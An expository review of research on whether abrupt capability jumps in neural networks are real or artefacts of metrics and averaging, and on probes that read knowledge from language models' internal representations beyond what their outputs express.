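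Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily from 26% to 74%. But a researcher who trains one network of each size has a 54% chance of seeing the score jump once from 10% to 90% and never drop. The median score also jumps, between the second and third sizes.

In the design Berti and colleagues describe, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition problems, then tested them on longer problems than those in training. Pretraining hundreds of language models was impractical, so they took two existing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained 80 copies further on mixtures of news text and exam questions. The copies split into groups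 even under a continuous per-token loss, and for two of the mixtures a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single group (p < 0.001).

Each run's success or failure is therefore real, but when a curve shows only one run per model size, the size at which it jumps depends partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues also found that the split into two groups can appear abruptly at some minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeed. A capacity threshold can therefore coexist with a gradual rise in the probability of success.

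The language-model experiment is less conclusive than the one with small transformers. All the copies shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment may not show how much complete pretraining runs differ. Barez and colleagues cite a study by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities mostly appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

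Averaging over many models can hide a sudden jump. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. But the models came from many families with different training. If one family improved abruptly at 7 billion weights and another at 30 billion, the pooled curve could still be smooth.

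### A smooth loss made of jumps

An average over different kinds of question can hide changes too. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, gives the example of a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. If accuracy on the easy half falls from 90% to 70% while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy stays at 50%.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth fall of a language model's loss hides a long series of jumps. Their model makes three assumptions:

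- What a network learns consists of separate skills, which it either has or lacks.
- The network learns the most frequently used skills first.
- The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that need the kth skill is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that learning this skill lowers the loss on the prediction by a fixed amount, Δ. After the network has learned n skills, its excess loss comes from those it still lacks:

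excess loss = Δ × (share needing skill n + 1 + share needing skill n + 2 + …)

For large n, one can replace the sum by an integral. The integral of k^(−(α + 1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

excess loss ∝ n^(−α)

If each skill takes up the same amount of a network's capacity, n is proportional to the number of weights, and the excess loss falls as that number to the power −α.

To find how the loss depends on the amount of data, suppose the network must encounter a skill a fixed number of times to learn it. With D examples, it learns the skills whose frequency is above a constant divided by D, so the number of skills learned, n, grows as D^(1/(α + 1)). The excess loss then falls as D^(−α/(α + 1)). This also describes progress during training if every example is new.

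With α = 1, the unlearned skills account for about 5.8% of predictions after the network has learned ten skills and 0.6% after it has learned a hundred. Learning the hundredth skill removes all the excess loss on the predictions that need it, but lowers the average loss by only 0.006% of Δ, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. The many-task parity experiment described earlier shows the same effect in real networks, since the total loss fell far more gradually than the loss on individual tasks.

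Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power laws on artificial datasets. For language models, they used gradients to sort predictions into groups that seem to need the same skill. The group frequencies roughly followed a power law that fit the observed fall in loss, but they call this finding tentative.

A power-law loss is weak evidence for discrete skills, because other theories predict it too. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives power-law frequencies from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), the power law comes from barriers that training must cross. If the time to cross a barrier of height B is e^B, and the share of barriers higher than B is e^(−μB), then the share not yet crossed at time t is t^(−μ).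 Ziyin and colleagues' quadratic forms also give a power law. To find out whether a smooth loss consists of jumps, researchers have to examine the separate losses that make up the average.

The simplest way to tell whether a jump lies in the network or in the metric is to follow individual predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, as the discrete-skills model predicts. The loss on some individual tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across runs, so these changes are unlikely to be noise.

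### Breakthroughs hidden in the loss

One prediction may depend on several skills, so its loss curve can be the sum of several changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by example and by direction in weight space. Its method, POLCA, has three steps.

It first finds the directions in which the loss curves most steeply at successive checkpoints, keeping each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. It then discards any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run, since the weights may only have been oscillating there.

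Next, it calculates how much the movement along each direction b changed the loss on each example x:

change ≈ (gradient of the loss on x · b) × (change in weights · b) + a curvature term

Suppose the gradient of one example's loss along two directions is (2, 1), and the weights move by (−0.1, 0.2). If we ignore curvature, the first direction changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by +0.2. The example's loss stays flat, although the network has improved in one respect and got worse in another.

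The last step, done separately for each direction, adds up these changes over training and groups examples with similar curves. An example can therefore belong to several groups, one for each skill it requires.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. They knew of two kinds of skill in advance, handling each digit position and carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not carrying:

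| What they grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by POLCA direction | 97.3% | 35.5% |

About half of the digits that can receive a carry do receive one, so 51.4% is little better than chance. The 97.3% is the highest value among groups from many directions. Choosing the highest value favours POLCA, but one group from the second direction already reached 90%.

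They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group they could describe by one or two parts of speech. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss on similar noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. Some of these loss curves changed abruptly while the ordinary loss remained smooth.

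This is good evidence that an ordinary loss curve can hide the learning of specific concepts, but weaker evidence that the learning was sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the largest increase in a curve's slope from one interval to the next, and count it as hidden if it comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 35.5% is the share of groups that changed late, whether or not they changed abruptly. For a falling loss, the formula as printed picks the point where the fall slows down, not where it starts. In the English experiment, one group per direction is a lenient standard, and the researchers refined the labels by hand. They also didn't test whether blocking movement along a direction would prevent the model from learning the matching concept.

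Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report another change that doesn't show in the loss. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and at one point in training its output switched from fragments to recognisable words. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the number of correct words can jump for the same reason as an exact-match score. They nevertheless present their word statistics as free of arbitrary cutoffs.

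### Checks for a claim of sudden learning

These results suggest several checks:

- Say what is changing. The biographies experiment found thresholds in model size and data mixture, which are not evidence of sudden learning during training. For a claim about training time, the choice of a linear or logarithmic axis matters too.
- Score the same outputs continuously, and compare the result with informed guessing. The GPT-3 jumps failed the first test. The early gains in Du and colleagues' Brier scores failed the second.
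- Use enough questions and enough closely spaced models or checkpoints. A hundred questions can make a weak ability look absent, and four model sizes can't locate a jump.
- Repeat the training with different seeds and plot every run. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a single run per size could show a jump where the odds of success were rising smoothly, and an average could hide the split between success and failure.
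- Break down the average by type of question, example or skill before calling learning gradual. Carrying was invisible in the ordinary loss curves for addition.
- Measure how long the change took. The rule for dating breakthroughs in the POLCA study, which looks for the largest increase in slope, gives a date for any curve, even a gradual one.
- Count how many places one looked. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations. A few will show jumps by chance.
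- Look for the mechanism and intervene on it. A jump that passes all the other checks is a real change in behaviour, but the parts behind it may still have changed gradually. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became better at continuing repeated sequences, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

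## Knowledge that finished language models hold but do not express

When a network's outputs lag behind its representations, more training may close the gap. Some image generators, for example, began to draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts about 2,000 steps after interventions could first make them do so. A finished language model gets no more training, so any remaining gap persists. There is little reason to expect every gap to close before training ends. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text like its training data, which may contain a fact many times but never in answer to the kind of question a user would ask.

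Tests of a finished model can show how much of its knowledge a benchmark misses, but not when or how suddenly the model learned a fact. A study that uses a model's answers to date its learning would miss the same knowledge.

### Knowing a fact as ranking its answers

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, since it can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing tokens. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured knowledge by how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they collected many plausible answers, scored each one and calculated

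K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A random ranking gives a K of about 0.5. If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which counts as full knowledge of the fact. The same model can have a high K with one scoring method and a low K with another.

They used three external scores, which need only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens:

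- The probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.
- The same probability adjusted for length, using the geometric mean. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 have a product of 0.01 and a geometric mean of 0.1.
- The probability that the model picks "correct" over "incorrect" when a prompt shows it the question with a proposed answer.

The internal score comes from a linear probe. The model reads the question followed by an answer, and the probe uses the resulting representation to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if its average K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

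One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
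| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

"Volvo" has a higher generation probability than every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of them, so K is 3/8. Adjusting the probabilities for answer length lowers K to 2/8. Asking the model to check each answer raises K to 5/8, counting the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

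The example also shows that a perfect K can mean little. All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so it would reject all six answers if we used it to accept or reject them at a cutoff of 0.5. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also score 8/8, even though it uses no information about buses.

### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, which are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers manually checked 1,080 of the grades.

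The probe gave the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, and it is much of the reason Llama's gap is small. The size of the gap therefore depends on which external scores are tested. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and only three were tested.

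For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Luck probably explains few of these cases. The spouse questions had more than 200 candidate answers each on average, and a random ranking of 200 candidates would put the right one first only 0.5% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe in a way that made this result less likely. Its examples of correct answers were the model's default answers, and its examples of incorrect ones came from unusually random sampling, so a probe that had merely learned to recognise probable answers would have ranked the never-generated ones low.

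However, the probe may also have learned in training to prefer names written in the dataset's style, which could have favoured the result. The correct training examples all matched the dataset's wording exactly, and so did the answers that the researchers added by hand.

### Later tests of the claim

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same question without a probe. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, the model had to name the club where Oasis played its first gig, and to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

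GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could reason before answering. Across models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. Rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be encoded but much harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may be enough to bring out some knowledge that seems accessible only from a model's internals.

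These criteria make some gap between encoded and known facts almost inevitable, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that independently passed each of the four tests 93% of the time would pass all of them only 75% of the time. But the scoring less easily explains the finding that recall drops much more than encoding for rare facts.

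Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own representations predict its success better than another model's do. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On full test sets, probes on another model's representations mostly did just as well. But the models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions (both right or both wrong), so a probe could do well just by recognising easy questions. On the factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own representations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. This is modest evidence that a model's representations contain factual information specific to that model, although predicting success is a different task from ranking answers.

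The most detailed criticism comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time. A probe on its representations still separated valid from invalid conclusions well.

Much of that information had reached the output. The model chooses its answer by the margin, which is its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Suppose that valid conclusions have margins near 6 and invalid ones near 4. All the margins are positive, so the model always says "yes", but a cut-off at 5 would separate the two groups. Villuri and colleagues measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one:

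| Model size | Correct answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

Moving the cut-off, which required no access to the model's internals, raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. The largest model's accuracy fell for a different reason: 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

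Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. This is a strong objection to studies that compare a probe with a model's answers, and it may apply to *FactoryBench* (2026). The paper reports that a probe could detect faults in industrial machines with 83% accuracy from a language model's representations, while the model's yes-or-no answers were biased towards reporting a fault. A better cut-off on the output scores might close much of the gap between the answers and the probe.

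The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change how the answers rank, so it doesn't change K. Gekhman and colleagues' third external score is also a margin of the kind that Villuri and colleagues recommend, converted to a probability. A misplaced cut-off therefore can't explain the 40% gap. The two studies' results may differ because one tested logic and the other tested obscure facts.

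### Did the probe find the knowledge or learn it?

A probe could succeed by memorising its training labels. Random-label controls, which measure a probe's selectivity, can detect this. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports that nonlinear probes placed the right colour for an object among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. The controls showed that the probes were relying on how common each colour was, and Nadaf rejected six apparent successes. Gekhman and colleagues instead trained and tested their probe on different facts, so it could not have memorised, for example, the author of a book in the test set.

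The probe can, however, learn general signs of a correct answer. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, their probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible by themselves. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the representations did. A similar baseline for the factual questions would show how much of the probe's success comes from the wording of the answers.

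A linear probe can recover information even from an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (October 2026) concluded that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation". Their evidence that it isn't sufficient includes a simulation with two hidden coordinates. A linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 random features. But in a random network with 1,024 features, the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variance in the representation, compared with 99% in a network of the same size trained with weight decay to report the coordinates.

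DINOv3, a pretrained image model, gave an intermediate result. A probe could predict 88% of the variance in the positions of objects in a scene. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the model's representation, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. A linear probe can also fail to detect a feature that has its own direction in the representation, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

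Kutluozen and colleagues require the concepts of interest to account for most of the variation in a representation, a standard that no single fact in a language model could meet. Their experiments also cover only vision models. The lesson that applies to factual knowledge is to compare the probe with one trained on the representations of an untrained network.

Researchers have also tried removing what a probe reads. Wang and colleagues credit Elazar and colleagues with using such removal to test whether a model relies on a concept, by measuring how much its performance changes afterwards. But the removal is often incomplete. If a representation holds the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this in small networks that tracked properties such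 as how deeply brackets were nested. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after one direction was removed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports similar behaviour for a direction that separates true from false statements.

Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Removing a single direction had made some of these representations look irrelevant to the task.

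Even completely removing a fact from the representation would be a weak test of hidden knowledge, because outputs that don't express the fact should change little without it. Strengthening the signal and checking whether the model then generates the right answer would be more informative. Park and colleagues did this with colour in their image generators.

Researchers who use probes have a good reply to several of these doubts. A claim of hidden knowledge requires only that the information comes from the model, not that concepts dominate the representation. A random network can preserve an object's position because it is visible in the picture, but a book's title usually gives no clue to its author. If a simple probe trained on other books ranks the right author first, the information most likely comes from the language model's weights, unless the wording of the candidates gives the answer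 away. Probes also don't always find the information they are trained to detect. Villuri and colleagues described four to six moves on a grid to the smallest model and asked whether a stated endpoint was right. The model couldn't follow paths that long, and the probe's AUC was only 0.58.

The reply deals well with memorisation and random features, but cues in the answers remain the most serious alternative explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' results.

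### Correct outputs that a linear probe can miss

A network can also give correct outputs when a linear probe fails to find the information they depend on. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that store the items of a sequence at different orders of magnitude, so any direction in the representation contains information about several items.

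A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a piece of information, because the network may store it in a form the probe cannot read. For example, the digits 4 and 7 can be stored as the single number 4.7. A program can recover both digits by reading the 4, subtracting it and reading the remaining 0.7. A linear probe can only multiply the stored number by a constant and add another constant, so its output rises or falls steadily as the number increases. It cannot recover the second digit, which climbs from 0 to 9 and drops back to 0 at every whole number.

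Nadaf found a related pattern in language models, using the model's own output layer instead of a trained probe to look for answers. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the output layer could not decode the right answers from any intermediate layer, but adding a vector computed from examples of the task made the model perform it. A nonlinear probe recovered the answers in five of the ten. In the other five, the model may not have computed the answer until the vector was added, so these cases are less clear than those in the recurrent networks.

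### Readable information that the output does not need

A model reading a report that quotes an abusive message can represent the abuse without repeating it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which sparse features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and left the toxicity score almost the same.

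The model did use some of what the probe read. Removing the features that contributed to both changed the next token in 38% of cases. Palit and colleagues looked only at the next token, so the other features might affect later tokens.

The separation was less clear-cut for truth, which is closer to factual knowledge. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. Removing features that aligned with a truth probe but had little estimated influence on the answer reversed 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked highly on both measures reversed 13–27%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were closer, at 8.5% and 12.2%. Features that seemed to matter only for the probe were therefore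 mostly, but not entirely, irrelevant to the answers.

### What an internal score needs

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds a test between reading a property with a probe and changing the output by intervention. The same probe must still work, without retraining, when the researchers change the input in a known way. This guards against a probe that seems to detect the robot's target but actually detects a red mug, because the mug was the target in every training example.

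Applied to factual knowledge, these standards and the criticisms above suggest the following tests:

| Doubt | Test | Status in Gekhman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised the facts | Train it on different facts | Done |
| The outputs contain the same ranking | Compare with the best output-based score, including prompts with worked examples | Three scores, no worked examples |
| The wording gives the answer away | Compare with a baseline that sees only the text | Not reported |
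| The ranking depends on the phrasing | Reword the questions without retraining the probe | One phrasing per question |
| The probe finds knowledge where there is none | Include facts that the model could not have learned | Not reported |
| The model cannot use the information | Strengthen the signal and see whether the right answer appears | Not reported |

The last test matters more for claims about what a model could be made to output than for claims about what its representations contain.

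An internal score also has to be in the same units as the benchmark. A K of 0.7 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 70%, since random ranking already gives a K of about 0.5. Gekhman and colleagues offer one way to convert to accuracy: let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers and grade its choice. Averaged over the three models, this raised accuracy from 21.2% for the default answers to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, accuracy reached 32.0%. The 23.7% can fairly be reported beside a benchmark result, because anyone with a trained probe and access to the model's representations could achieve it. Reaching 32.0% required already having the correct answers, so that figure is better treated as an estimate of what the model's own sampling leaves out.
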